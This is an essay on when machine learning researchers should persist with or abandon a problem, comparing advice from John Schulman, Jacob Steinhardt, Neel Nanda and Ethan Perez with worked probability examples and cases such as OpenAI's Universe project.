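# John Schulman's advice against switching machine learning problems too often

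## What Schulman advises and why

John Schulman researches reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, as Patel (2026) notes in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. In December 2017 Schulman wrote an essay of advice for the OpenAI Fellows programme, for people near the start of a research career, and posted it on a personal website in January 2020. Most of the essay is about choosing problems and organising one's time, but a short passage headed "When to Switch Problems" discusses whether to carry on or start something else when work is going badly, a decision that comes up in almost every project. *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) argues that researchers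 more often make the mistake of giving up on a problem too soon than of staying with it too long.

Schulman uses "problem", "idea" and "project" almost interchangeably in the passage, so what counts as switching problems needs to be defined carefully. A problem is a question or goal, such as getting a simulated robot to learn to run. An approach is a general way of attacking that problem, and an implementation is one version of the approach, with its own code, data and settings. If the robot keeps falling over and the researcher changes a setting and runs the program again, that is a new implementation. If the researcher gives up on a whole family of learning algorithms and tries another, that is a new approach. The researcher switches problems only when they leave the robot unfinished and take up something else.

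### The passage on switching

Schulman begins by noting that hard problems take a long time, and that researchers in experimental machine learning cannot easily tell whether they have given an idea a fair trial. A good idea may show no early evidence of working because one detail is wrong. Other ideas will fail however long anyone works on them, and for the first few months the two kinds can look the same.

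Schulman mainly warns against switching problems too often, which in Schulman's experience is "a more common failure mode than not switching enough". Typically, a researcher in the middle of a long slog comes across another promising idea and wants to jump to it. Schulman recommends trying the new idea if it is quick to test and has a large potential upside. More commonly, though, the first results on the new idea will also disappoint, and getting anything significant out of it will take the same sustained effort as the old one.

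Schulman advises researchers to check whether they switch problems too often by looking back over several months of their own work. Many small dead ends are fine, but most of the time should have gone to projects that ended in something like a paper or a blog post. He sees a problem if a substantial share went to half-finished projects that had not definitely failed and that the researcher dropped for a newer idea. His warning is mainly about the temptation to pursue new ideas, and he does not object to researchers abandoning an approach because they have shown that it cannot work. Jacob Steinhardt, another machine learning researcher, has a method for finding such failures early.

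The look back requires a record, so Schulman recommends keeping a notebook with daily entries and reviewing it every week or two. The review condenses the entries into findings, insights, progress on code and next steps. Schulman also keeps a separate list of ideas and projects for later, as a way to save a tempting idea without making it the top priority.

Schulman's last suggestion in the passage is to set aside a fixed amount of time, say one day a week, for something quite different from the main project. He says he had not tried this. He compares it to "epsilon-greedy" exploration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. An epsilon-greedy program usually takes the action it currently estimates to be best, but with a small probability, called epsilon, it takes a random one. Without the random actions, the program might never correct an estimate that was too low. One working day in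 five corresponds to an epsilon of 0.2, although a researcher would be unlikely to choose the side project at random. The fixed budget also limits the time spent exploring, unlike an unplanned jump to a new project.

Schulman bases all this on personal experience from five years of graduate school, two years at OpenAI, and some time advising others. Schulman gives no count of cases, and this kind of experience could mislead. Any adviser can see the projects abandoned by someone who switches too often, but someone who stays too long on a mediocre problem may well publish a mediocre paper, which nobody counts as a failure to switch. The look back would miss this too, since it counts deliverables. Elsewhere in the guide, Schulman does discuss mediocre problems, and names work on unimportant problems as the main reason gifted, hard-working people fail to do great research. That is in slight tension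 with the passage on switching, because the remedy for an unimportant problem is presumably to leave it. The claim is also only about which mistake is more common, not which does more harm, and a single three-year mistake could outweigh many three-week ones.

Schulman's advice is less rigid than it may seem because he prefers what the guide calls goal-driven research. In idea-driven research, someone reads a paper, thinks of a way to improve on its method, and starts a project to test the idea. In goal-driven research, the researcher picks a capability that does not yet exist, tries a variety of existing methods, and then develops better ones. Schulman recommends goal-driven research for most people, partly because many researchers read the same papers and arrive at the same improvements, and partly because a vivid goal makes it easier to stick with a long programme through its ups and downs.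 A goal also lets a researcher discard one approach after another without switching problems, whereas an idea-driven researcher has nothing left to pursue if the idea fails.

### What a failed attempt shows

The passage relies on three premises, though Schulman does not lay them out as an argument. The first is that one wrong detail can make a sound idea appear not to work. The second is that new ideas look better than they are because nobody has run into their difficulties yet. The third is that half-finished work yields little.

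To illustrate the first of these with invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks an approach has a 30% chance of being sound. Each independent implementation has a 20% chance of producing promising results if the approach is sound, and no chance if it is unsound. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the approach is sound after n failures is 0.3 × 0.8ⁿ divided by (0.3 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.7).

| Failed implementations | Probability that the approach is sound | Chance that the next implementation shows signs of life |
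|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 26% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 12% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.9% |

One failure barely changes the estimated probability that an approach is sound, and a researcher who always quits after the first failure will abandon four in five sound approaches. This depends heavily on how often sound approaches fail in implementation. If a sound approach worked in 80% of implementations, a single failure would cut the probability from 30% to 8%, and quitting early would be reasonable. Schulman's premise is therefore a claim about machine learning in particular, or at least about the parts of it where small, hard-to-notice errors make a sound approach fail.

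The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they are not. Suppose all ten implementations share code with a bug that alone decides the outcome. Then the ten failures carry only as much information as one, and the probability should stay at 26% when the researcher thinks it has fallen to 4%. Running an eleventh version with slightly different settings would not help, but testing the shared code on a task with a published answer might. Schulman recommends reimplementing known results for a related reason. The researcher knows what performance to expect, so feedback comes much faster.

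So far this supports patience in judging an idea, but not yet staying with it. In the table, a fresh approach with the same 30% prior has a 6.0% chance of showing signs of life on its first trial, while the old approach has a 5.1% chance after one failure. If starting afresh took no time, the researcher should switch after every failure. But suppose a new approach takes three weeks to set up, each implementation takes a week, and eight weeks remain. After one failure, staying gives about a 21% chance of seeing signs of life and moving gives about 20%. After two failures, the chance from staying drops to 18%, and moving is the better choice.

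That is much less persistence than Schulman has in mind, I think because the toy model leaves out learning. In real research, a failed run can expose the detail that was wrong and make the next version better. If two failures taught the researcher enough to raise the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 30%, staying would again be as good as switching. This case for persistence therefore depends on whether the failures are informative. After three failed runs, a researcher has a reason to go on only if they can say what those runs ruled out.

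### New ideas and unfinished ones

The second premise seems plausible. After two months, a researcher knows the current idea's bugs, slow training runs and awkward exceptions. The new idea has similar problems, but the researcher hasn't run into them yet. Schulman does not mention a selection effect that also favors the new idea. Many ideas come along during a long project, and the researcher is tempted by whichever looks best at the time. Some of its appeal will be real, but the idea that looks best also tends to be one the researcher has overestimated. A fair comparison would be between the new idea and the current one as it looked on its first day.

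None of this makes the new idea worse than the old one; the researcher just knows less about it. Schulman's exception for quick trials is sensible because a trial replaces a guess with some evidence. But if sound ideas often show nothing at first, as the first premise holds, then a disappointing afternoon with the new idea is weak evidence against it, just as a disappointing week was weak evidence against the old one. Quick trials can catch the occasional easy success, but they are a poor way to decide which of two difficult ideas deserves the next six months.

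Advice to "finish what you started" need not commit the sunk-cost fallacy of carrying on because of the effort already spent, though that is an obvious objection to the third premise. If the current project has a 40% chance of success with four weeks of work left, and a new project has a 50% chance with twelve weeks left, the current one offers 10 percentage points of success per remaining week and the new one about 4. If the two results would be worth the same and the researcher has some decent use for the eight weeks saved, finishing is the better choice. The months already spent matter only because they have reduced the work left to do. For the two projects to offer equal value per remaining week, the new project's result would have to be worth 2.4 times as much.

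The argument's weak point is the four-week estimate. Estimates of remaining time often slip, and if four weeks turn into ten, the advantage is gone. The new project's twelve weeks will probably slip too, perhaps by a larger factor, so a researcher who corrects one estimate should also correct the other. But if a project has been "four weeks from done" since the spring, its estimate should be based on that history. The argument also favours only projects that are near the end. In the first month of a long project, the old idea needs as much further work as the new one, so the third premise gives no reason to prefer either.

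An ambitious project can be useful even if it is left half-finished, as long as some of its parts are completed. During the first half of his PhD at UC Berkeley, Schulman worked on robots that could handle deformable objects, beginning with a robot that tied knots in rope. One subproblem was trajectory optimisation, which means computing a good path for the robot's movements. Schulman says that this work became the most influential product of the knot-tying project.

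### Schulman's own record

The guide's main example of sticking with one problem comes from the second half of the same PhD. Schulman's new goal was to get a simulated three-dimensional robot to learn to run from scratch, and after some exploration he settled on policy gradient methods. A policy is the rule a program uses to choose its actions. A policy gradient method estimates which small changes to the policy would raise the expected reward, makes them, and repeats. Q-learning, the main alternative, instead learns to predict the total reward that will follow each possible action, then picks the action with the highest prediction.

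While Schulman was getting his first results with policy gradients, DeepMind showed that a form of Q-learning with neural networks could learn to play Atari games from the screen image. Many researchers rushed to improve Q-learning and apply it to Atari. Schulman carried on with locomotion and policy gradients, and this work led to three algorithms. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) makes the gradient estimates less noisy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a descendant of TRPO, became the best known of the three.

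This example supports persistence, but Schulman had already explored Q-learning and concluded that it did not suit the locomotion tasks. In the doctoral thesis *Optimizing Expectations*, Schulman (2016) explains part of the reasoning. Methods of this kind are hard to analyse because it is unclear how errors in their successive updates build up, and they had not performed well across as wide a range of tasks as policy gradients. Schulman acknowledges that they tend to need less data when they do work. Policy gradients were also already showing some signs of working, so the example does not cover the harder situation from which the advice starts, in which a researcher has worked for months and seen no results.

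Schulman had lost confidence in the versions of Q-learning available at the time, which was enough to decide what to work on the next year, but he had not shown why the approach could not work. On the podcast TalkRL in 2022, he named TD3 and SAC, two algorithms that appeared a little after PPO, as "pretty solid value-based methods". Both learn predictions of the kind used in Q-learning, and researchers have tested both widely on simulated locomotion.

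Schulman has also made some large switches. Manke, who interviewed Schulman for UC Berkeley, mentions an undergraduate degree in physics, and in the thesis Schulman thanks the university for allowing a move from its neuroscience programme to computer science. Schulman later changed goals from knots to running, partly because deep learning had just broken through in speech recognition and computer vision, and Schulman saw that the same was bound to happen in reinforcement learning. By the guide's own account, then, Schulman's best-known work followed a switch to a newer and more exciting idea. This is consistent with the advice, because the knot-tying years had produced finished work, the new goal lasted for years, and two goals in one PhD is not frequent switching. But "stay longer" is not the whole lesson of Schulman's career, since the change of goal was its most valuable decision.

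### Universe, an idea that came too early

OpenAI's failed Universe project is a harder test of this advice. Universe, announced in 2016, was a large collection of games and web tasks on which researchers hoped to train a single general agent. Schulman discussed it in a December 2025 interview with Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of his remarks, he said the idea was right but perhaps a decade too early, the system was unwieldy, and the trained models did not generalise. Andrej Karpathy, who worked within Universe on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, was blunter. In an October 2025 conversation with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the attempt "so early that we shouldn't have been working on that".

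Karpathy's explanation is that the rewards were too sparse. An agent that starts from nothing can only press keys and click at random until something earns a reward, and on a web page that may never happen. If a task needs ten correct clicks in a row, with fifty places to click each time, a random agent succeeds about once in 10¹⁷ tries. The researchers lacked a language model, trained beforehand on large amounts of text, that would give the agent some grasp of what was on the page before reinforcement learning began. OpenAI's later computer-use agent starts from such a model. The Decoder traces that agent back to Universe and to a related OpenAI project called World of Bits, and quotes Issa Fulford of OpenAI as saying that the model has to be able to complete tasks at a basic level before reinforcement learning can start.

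Universe fits Schulman's description of a sound idea that shows no signs of life, yet persisting with it in 2017 would have been a mistake. Like the bug that sits in every implementation, the same ingredient was missing from each version of Universe, so another version would have failed for the same reason. The failures were good evidence about whether the idea could work that year, but weak evidence about whether it was sound. Schulman's passage doesn't separate these questions when it divides ideas into those with one detail wrong and those doomed to fail. Universe fits neither group, because it needed a technology that other people would take years to build, and nobody on the project could have supplied it by working harder on web pages.

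In 2017 no one could have predicted when language models would be good enough to browse the web, but the team could have detected the sparse rewards at the time by running an untrained agent for a few days and counting how often it earned any reward. A count near zero would have been a reason to stop, or at least to look for a different starting point. Schulman's review of several months' work doesn't include this kind of check, because it measures what a researcher finished, not why the rest stalled.

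Schulman told TalkRL that World of Bits, a project that tried to control a web browser from the raw pixels on the screen, was "way too early", and that OpenAI more or less abandoned it for a few years. Someone looking back in 2018 would have counted it among the half-finished projects. Once OpenAI had strong language models, researchers could give them the text of web pages instead of pixels, and the old idea became one of the sources of WebGPT, a 2021 system that searches the web and answers questions with citations. The first WebGPT experiments, on trivia questions, did not take long to get running and made it fairly clear that the browsing would work.

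## Steinhardt's method of finding failure early

The Universe team could have learned within days that an untrained agent almost never earned a reward. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (Steinhardt, 2018) is an essay about looking for such checks first. A stochastic decision process is a game of many rounds in which the player takes an action, learns something that depends partly on chance, and chooses again. In research, the actions are experiments, calculations and attempts at proofs. Steinhardt gives the player two competing goals, maximizing the chance of eventual success and minimizing the time spent.

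### Which part to do first

When every part of a project had to succeed, Steinhardt used to start with the easiest part and work up to the hardest, which is a comfortable way to warm up. Often he then met a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and had to scrap the plan, which made most of his earlier work useless. For instance, he might spend a while struggling to give an algorithm good statistical properties, and only then realise that it was too inflexible for realistic uses.

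A well-known remedy is to start with the hardest part. Teller (2016), in *Tackle the Monkey First*, imagines a team that must teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal, and advises spending no time on the pedestal. The example is little help when every part of a project might fail, because nobody doubts that the team can build a pedestal, and any sensible rule would put a part that cannot fail last.

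Steinhardt points out that calling a task "hard" conflates how likely it is to fail with how long it takes. Task A is a long, tricky calculation of a familiar kind, with a 90% chance of success in 12 hours. Task B is unfamiliar, with a 65% chance of success in 2 hours. B should come first, even though A takes more work. Starting with A takes 12 hours plus a 90% chance of another 2, or 13.8 hours on average. Starting with B takes 2 hours plus a 65% chance of another 12, or 9.8 hours on average. Steinhardt's rule is to start with the task that gives the most information per unit of time about whether the project can work.

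### Two ways to calculate the order

Steinhardt quantifies this rule in two ways, which give conflicting answers for one of his examples. In that example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard task takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance.

One method compares how much time a failure would save under each order. If the easy task comes first, it has a 10% chance of failing and saving 240 minutes of work on the hard one, so the expected saving is 24 minutes. If the hard task comes first, it has a 60% chance of failing and saving 30 minutes of work on the easy one, so the expected saving is 18 minutes. The easy task should therefore come first, although the order would change if the hard task took only 2 hours or the easy one had a 95% chance of success.

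The other method uses a failure rate. Suppose that at every moment of work on a task, the researcher is equally likely to discover that it cannot be done. If λ is the rate of such discoveries per hour, the chance of working for T hours without one is e^(−λT). This must equal the task's success probability p, so

λ = ln(1/p) / T

For the easy task, λ is ln(1/0.9)/0.5, or about 0.21 per hour. For the hard task it is ln(1/0.4)/4, or about 0.23. The researcher should start with the task that has the higher rate, which is now the hard one.

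The reversal comes from the methods' different assumptions about when failure shows up. Both methods in effect divide the chance of failure by the average time spent on the task. The time-saved method assumes the researcher learns of a failure only at the end, so a failed attempt at the hard task takes the full 4 hours. The failure-rate method assumes failure can show up at any point. Because the hard task fails more often than not, its average time drops to about 2.6 hours, while the average for the easy task barely changes.

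| Task | Chance of failure | Average hours if failure shows only at the end | Failure chance per hour | Average hours if failure can show at any point | Failure chance per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Hard | 60% | 4.00 | 0.15 | 2.62 | 0.23 |

In this example, the better order saves only 6 minutes out of about four hours under the first assumption, and less than 2 minutes under the second. Steinhardt says that the numbers are made up, and that even with practice his estimates of task times are off by about 30% on average. If the hard task took 3 hours instead of 4, the time-saved method would give a tie. The rule is useful when one task is clearly the better one to do first, as with A and B, but it can't decide between tasks that score about the same.

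The time-saved method needs only a single sort, though Steinhardt prefers the failure rate for longer lists of tasks because the time-saved method seems to require comparing every possible order, and ten tasks have more than 3.6 million orders. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews research on the general version of this problem. If the parts are independent and all must succeed, testing them in increasing order of time required divided by probability of failure takes the least time on average. If the parts depend on each other or some must come before others, the problem becomes NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve large cases exactly. Many research projects have both complications.

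These formulas only help a researcher order the parts of a project, not decide when to quit it. Both assume that every part ends in clear success or failure, whereas Schulman's advice is for a researcher who has worked for months without reaching either.

### De-risking, ceilings and baselines

Steinhardt expects larger gains from learning about a task before doing it, which he calls de-risking. For each part of a project, the researcher looks for a low-effort way to become confident about whether it is feasible, and starts building in earnest only after checking as many parts as possible.

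Suppose a researcher wants to set up a dataset and train a model on it. Setting up the dataset means finding enough disk space, converting the files and adding data from other sources. This probably takes longer than the training and has to come first, so reordering the tasks doesn't help. But the researcher can first download a few thousand examples, read several by hand and compute some summary statistics. If the data turn out to be unsuitable, the researcher has lost little time. The researcher could check four datasets this way and conclude that no suitable one exists, without training a model on any of them.

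A ceiling is an upper limit on how well a system could perform. If one of a system's three components is difficult to build, the researcher can first substitute a "cheating" version that looks up answers in the test data. If the whole system still performs badly, building a real version of that component would not fix it. A baseline is the result of a simple or off-the-shelf method, and gives a quick lower limit. In a hypothetical case where the baseline scores 70% and the cheating system 73%, months of work on the difficult component could add at most about 3 points. Steinhardt warns that cheating may be counterproductive if that component is the project's main source of uncertainty, because the prototype does not resolve that uncertainty.

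In theoretical work, a counterexample can rule out a proof technique as well as a claim. If a technique would also prove the claim under a different assumption, and the claim is false under that assumption, the technique cannot work. The original claim may still be true, so the researcher can look for another proof.

Quick tests can also mislead. AI companies often choose training data by training small models on each candidate dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes a model, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. They then ranked 23 datasets twice, once using small models with standard learning rates and once using larger models with settings tuned to each dataset. The two rankings had a correlation below 0.75, where 1 would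 mean the same order. Using much smaller learning rates in the small models raised the correlation above 0.92. The usual test had judged each dataset by one training setup, and the better test took no more computation to run. But developing it took more than 20,000 training runs, and few researchers could do that many to validate a quick check of their own.

### What a failed experiment rules out

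Steinhardt pictures the possible approaches to a problem as a tree that branches at every step. If a plan has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, the tree contains 1,000 versions of the plan. If the researcher could test each step separately, 30 trials would cover every option, but the steps usually interact. A failed experiment then rules out only one version in 1,000, so a researcher who concludes "I tried X and it didn't work" has confused the approach with one implementation of it.

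Nobody can work through such a tree one version at a time, so the researcher needs reasons to rule out whole branches. After each failure, Steinhardt asks why it happened. The answer may show that a whole family of similar attempts would fail in the same way, or that a small change would get around the obstacle. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, though he'd had enough data to see this after a couple of weeks. He is therefore less keen than most people on publishing negative results, unless they come with an explanation of the failure.

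Steinhardt reports that he made little research progress for over a year before adopting this method, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average. He says other changes also contributed, but not how much. This is one person's experience, and people tend to try a new method after an unusually bad year, so some of the improvement might have come anyway. His estimate that sorting tasks by failure rate alone improves efficiency by a factor of 2 to 3 also looks optimistic, since doing B before A shortens the project by a factor of only 1.4, though longer projects with more tasks could gain more. The story of the wasted months is better evidence because it shows where the time would have been saved.

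### Agreement with Schulman, and what is left of the conflict

Steinhardt wants a solid argument that an approach is doomed before he rules it out. A feeling that it won't work, or a loss of motivation after a few failed attempts, may shift the probabilities a little, but he finds these much less reliable. Schulman similarly objects to researchers dropping projects that "were not definite failures", and Steinhardt's standard makes it clearer what a definite failure is. When Steinhardt feels pessimistic about an approach, he tries to show that it can't work, and if he fails, he often becomes more optimistic. He also wants researchers to try ideas with a low probability of success, which is more practical if they can rule out the bad ones quickly.

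Ruling out an approach is not the same as switching problems, so much of the apparent conflict between Steinhardt and Schulman disappears. Even so, they would probably spend the first month on a new idea differently. Steinhardt tries harder and earlier than other people he knows to show that his ideas cannot work, while Schulman worries about good ideas that seem to fail because of one wrong detail. Anyone who looks for flaws in a new idea will find plenty, and a later version could fix many of them. The danger is that an argument that seems to rule out the whole approach may depend on something particular to the versions tried so far. Steinhardt's high standard guards against this to some extent, but he has no estimate of how often such arguments are wrong.

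Often the researcher finds neither a fatal flaw nor any success. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this case mathematically. An agent divides its effort among approaches that may be valid or flawed, and can spend resources to think up new ones. The problem may be easy or hard, and even valid approaches succeed slowly on a hard problem, so after a failure the agent cannot tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. An agent that knows how hard the problem is should never return to an approach it has abandoned, but one that does not know should alternate between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. Continued failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem a month without success is only weak evidence against an approach.

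This is a good reason to distinguish losing confidence in an approach from ruling it out. An approach that has only been disappointing should stay on the list, since it can become worth another try after other approaches fail. But Wu assumes that the problem is worth attempting, so we can't use the model to decide when to leave one problem for another.

### When no cheap test exists

Steinhardt's method is less useful when several parts must all be right before anything works. He acknowledges this difficulty and gives the example of an experiment that produces no signal if any of three parts of the setup is wrong. A researcher who checks the parts one at a time might reject all of them.

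Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write programs for a type of puzzle it had never solved, even with 128 attempts per puzzle. Rewarding only programs that passed every test produced no improvement. Rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed helped for about 100 training steps, then progress stalled with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. The researchers then started with partial credit and switched to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. Someone who only tried the two rewards separately, or who gave up on the combination after 300 steps, would have missed this result.

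Patience would not have been enough, though. On a harder type of puzzle, the partial-credit stage never produced a fully correct program. It was more useful to know why the strict reward had failed. The training method learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it learns nothing if every attempt scores zero. This explanation applies to every version of the strict reward used on its own, and it suggests partial credit as a remedy. It also suggests checking whether the success rate during the long flat stretch is exactly zero or just above it. The two look almost the same on a graph, but the method can learn from the strict reward only if some attempts succeed.

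A test that costs less than the full experiment can still be expensive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that training methods which look better with little computing power can be worse with a lot. They could predict where a method's performance would level off by fitting an S-shaped curve to its earlier results. In their largest run, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor) to predict the results up to 100,000. Stopping a bad run halfway saves a lot of money, but the researcher still has to pay for the first half. The forecast also applies only to the implementation that produced the curve. When they computed the model's last layer with greater numerical precision, the predicted ceiling rose from 52% of problems solved to 61%.

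## Nanda's short sprints and how researchers combine speed with persistence

Neel Nanda, who heads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tells beginners to drop a project much sooner than Schulman would. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how AI models work by examining the numbers a model learns in training and the activity inside it as it runs. Many of their experiments take only minutes, and much of Nanda's advice depends on that speed.

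### Two hours, two days, two weeks

In 2025 Nanda recommended that newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on mini-projects of one to five days each. After that, he recommended working in sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint, researchers should spend an hour or two reviewing it, then pivot unless the project feels truly promising.

| Situation | Nanda's advice |
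|---|---|
| Two hours of a mini-project without learning anything | Try another approach |
| Two or three approaches that were dead ends | Feel free to pick another problem |
| Five hours of a longer project without learning anything new | Probably try another approach |
| Two days of a longer project without learning anything new | Seriously consider doing something else |
| End of a one- to two-week sprint | Move to another project unless this one is truly promising |

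Nanda uses "pivot" both for changing approach after two hours, which is not switching in Schulman's sense, and for moving to another project after a sprint. The hour and day limits count only time without learning, so a researcher can continue through repeated failures if they learn something from each one.

Nanda thinks beginners probably chose their first projects badly, since coming up with good research ideas is one of the slowest skills to learn. Beginners also tend to become confident in their ideas before they can recognise the bad ones. A first project is therefore useful mainly for what the beginner learns from it, and there is little reason to continue once the learning slows. Short projects also give more practice at deciding when to leave. A researcher on two-week sprints makes about 26 such decisions a year, compared with two for someone on six-month projects.

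Nanda also warns against switching too often, as Schulman does. He says that beginners who flit between ideas never learn how to get unstuck, and that people who constantly switch without exploring anything properly learn nothing.

### What counts as progress

To apply these limits, a researcher needs to know what counts as learning something. Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) divides a project into four stages. In ideation, researchers choose a problem. In exploration, they often don't yet know which questions to ask, and progress means gaining information. Understanding begins once they have a specific hypothesis, and progress means finding evidence for or against it. In distillation, they reduce the findings to a few claims, collect enough evidence to persuade a sceptic, and write up the work.

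Nanda says junior researchers often get stuck because they think they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They feel bad about having no hypothesis or obvious next step, though having neither is normal during exploration. Someone who makes several surprising observations in two weeks of exploring has made progress, even with nothing to publish. Under Schulman's standard of looking back over several months, those two weeks would count only if they led to a paper or blog post. The two standards should mostly agree over a longer period, since Nanda also wants beginners to write up the sprints that went well.

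### Leaving when progress is slow

Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, is also relaxed about leaving projects. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), he calls it "totally fine and great to switch projects" when returns diminish, because people in the middle of a project forget how many other exciting ones there are. In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, he describes a common trap in which a project progresses too slowly and never produces a result that clearly shows it works. Continuing always seems worthwhile because it would produce something, so Perez compares the project with specific alternatives. He suggests that junior researchers talk to others about promising directions, write a two-page plan for one of them, and perhaps pause their current project for a week to de-risk the new one.

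Perez made one such switch. While working mainly on another project, he spent about a fifth of his time commissioning questions from human writers to test whether language models express undesirable traits, such as a desire for power. Each round took about a week. Over one weekend he tried having a language model write the questions instead, and got hundreds of working tests. He then dropped his main project. The trial met both of Schulman's conditions for pursuing a new idea, since it was quick and had a large potential upside. The fifth of his time that Perez spent on the side project also resembled Schulman's weekly day for such work.

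Perez advises most junior researchers against splitting their time like this. He estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project produces almost nothing, because reading, meetings and keeping track of the work take up all that time. Working 30 hours leaves about 10 useful ones. On those figures, taking one day out of a 40-hour week would cut the useful hours from 20 to 12. This overhead is also a reason not to switch projects often, because the researcher has to learn the background of each new one.

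A commenter on the interview objected that choosing whatever seems quick and easy leads to mediocre projects that someone else would have done anyway. Perez replied that his approach suits people who think some existing research agendas are promising and need faster execution, and is wrong for people who don't. The objection also applies to Nanda's sprints, because a two-week limit favours problems that show results in that time, and these may not be the most important ones.

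### The swamp

Speed can also help researchers who stay with a problem. A commenter on Perez's tips describes a metaphor from slides by the computer scientist Michael Bernstein. Researchers are in a "swamp" when their project depends on a technique that has failed every way they have tried to apply it. They get out by testing ideas as fast as they can. The commenter finds this easier to apply than Steinhardt's method, because it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to show that an abstract idea in deep learning is false.

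Another commenter replied that people who study language models should rarely be in a swamp, because there are easier problems elsewhere. Leaving for those problems is sensible if they are also worth solving. Someone who needs this particular problem solved has to stay, and then speed helps only if the attempts differ in the right way. More versions of OpenAI's Universe agents would not have differed in that way.

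### Has quitting become too popular?

*Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, an anonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that praise for quitting may have gone too far. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. When the charity Center for Effective Aid Policy announced its closure there, readers gave the announcement 538 points. The author worries that people will come to see early setbacks as decisive, even though a project with a 20% chance of success may be worth pursuing if success would be transformative.

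Joey, a commenter familiar with the charity incubator AIM, replied that projects still tend to run for too long. If six charities were founded together, Joey would expect far more good to come from closing the bottom two after two years and moving their staff and money to the top two. That closure rate would be about double AIM's actual rate.

The post's author points out that Joey's argument is stronger for money than for people, because the successful charities can already attract talented staff. Researchers are more like founders than funders. They can move their time to a new project, but much of the code and detailed knowledge from the old one may be useless. Neither side has data on how many projects closed too early, which would be hard to collect because nobody sees what a closed project would have achieved.

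### Ways to combine the advice

A researcher can keep the same problem but change approaches quickly. Schulman's goal-driven research allows this, and Nanda's two-hour rule provides the speed, though neither researcher proposes combining them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Nanda's team, describes a project that worked this way. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that was present in all of its training data, without changing the data. They kept working on this problem through several unsuccessful methods and datasets before they found that they could remove the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts.

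Nanda himself proposes exploring in sprints first, then committing to a longer project once a sprint goes well. How long this takes depends on how often a worthwhile project looks promising within two weeks. If a quarter of sprints find a promising project, the chance of finding none in eight sprints, or about four months, is 10%. If only a tenth do, the chance is 43%. Schulman points out that good ideas can show no signs of life at first, which is a reason to worry about the lower rate.

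Nanda's team also recommends deciding at fixed times whether to continue. They set the length of an exploration in advance and, when it ends, ideally talk to someone outside the project. A researcher who still has no objective way to test their insights may extend the exploration once, by another fixed period. None of the authors mentions bad days, but fixed reviews should help with those too. Suppose a good project looks hopeless on one day in ten. Over ten working days, someone willing to quit on any of them has a 65% chance of hitting a bad day, compared with 10% for someone who decides only on the last day.

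Nanda also says that different people need different advice, because some get stuck in rabbit holes while others never start, waiting for a perfect opportunity. He tells readers to focus on the advice that addresses their own tendency and ignore the rest. *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* lists a feeling that ideas are scarce among the reasons some new researchers go too long without testing theirs. Researchers who feel this way will probably hold on to a poor idea, while those who see new ideas everywhere will be tempted to jump to another. Nanda assumes that readers know their own tendency. Schulman's look back is a way to check, though neither author links the two. Someone who finds five half-finished projects in their notebook probably needs longer sprints, while a single stalled project suggests shorter ones.

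### How long an experiment takes

Nanda suggests that beginners aim for a new plot every few minutes while exploring, if their experiments are quick enough. Perez tries to keep the experiments he runs often under about 16 hours, so that he can run one overnight, read the results in the morning and prepare the next one during the day. He treats reinforcement learning, which Schulman's robots used, as a last resort because it takes longer and needs more complicated code.

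*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes working with slow feedback. The researcher had an hour a day for the work and each run took a day, so they felt pressure to rush out something for each day's run. The work went better once they were willing to spend several days thinking, without starting any runs, until they had a strong hypothesis about what was wrong. Under Nanda's limits, someone in that position might have changed approach before the second result came in.

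Run length can greatly affect how much a researcher learns by a two-week deadline. In the earlier invented example, the researcher initially gives an approach a 30% chance of being sound. Overnight runs allow ten attempts in two working weeks, and if all ten fail independently, that probability falls to 4%. Week-long runs allow only two attempts, and if both fail, the probability is still 22%. It would therefore make more sense to limit the number of informative attempts than the number of weeks. Nanda's team partly allows for this by saying that the right period depends on how long and expensive the experiments are.

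### After two mediocre weeks

These combinations don't resolve one disagreement between Schulman and Nanda, who both write for newcomers. After two mediocre weeks, there is often no good reason either to continue a project or to stop, and in that case Schulman leans towards staying while Nanda leans towards leaving.

Suppose a newcomer wants to detect when a language model's answers are wrong. They train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input. Half the answers are wrong, so guessing would score 50%. After two weeks, the best probe scores 64%, and a baseline that uses only the model's stated confidence scores 62%. Meanwhile, a friend has suggested an exciting project on another topic.

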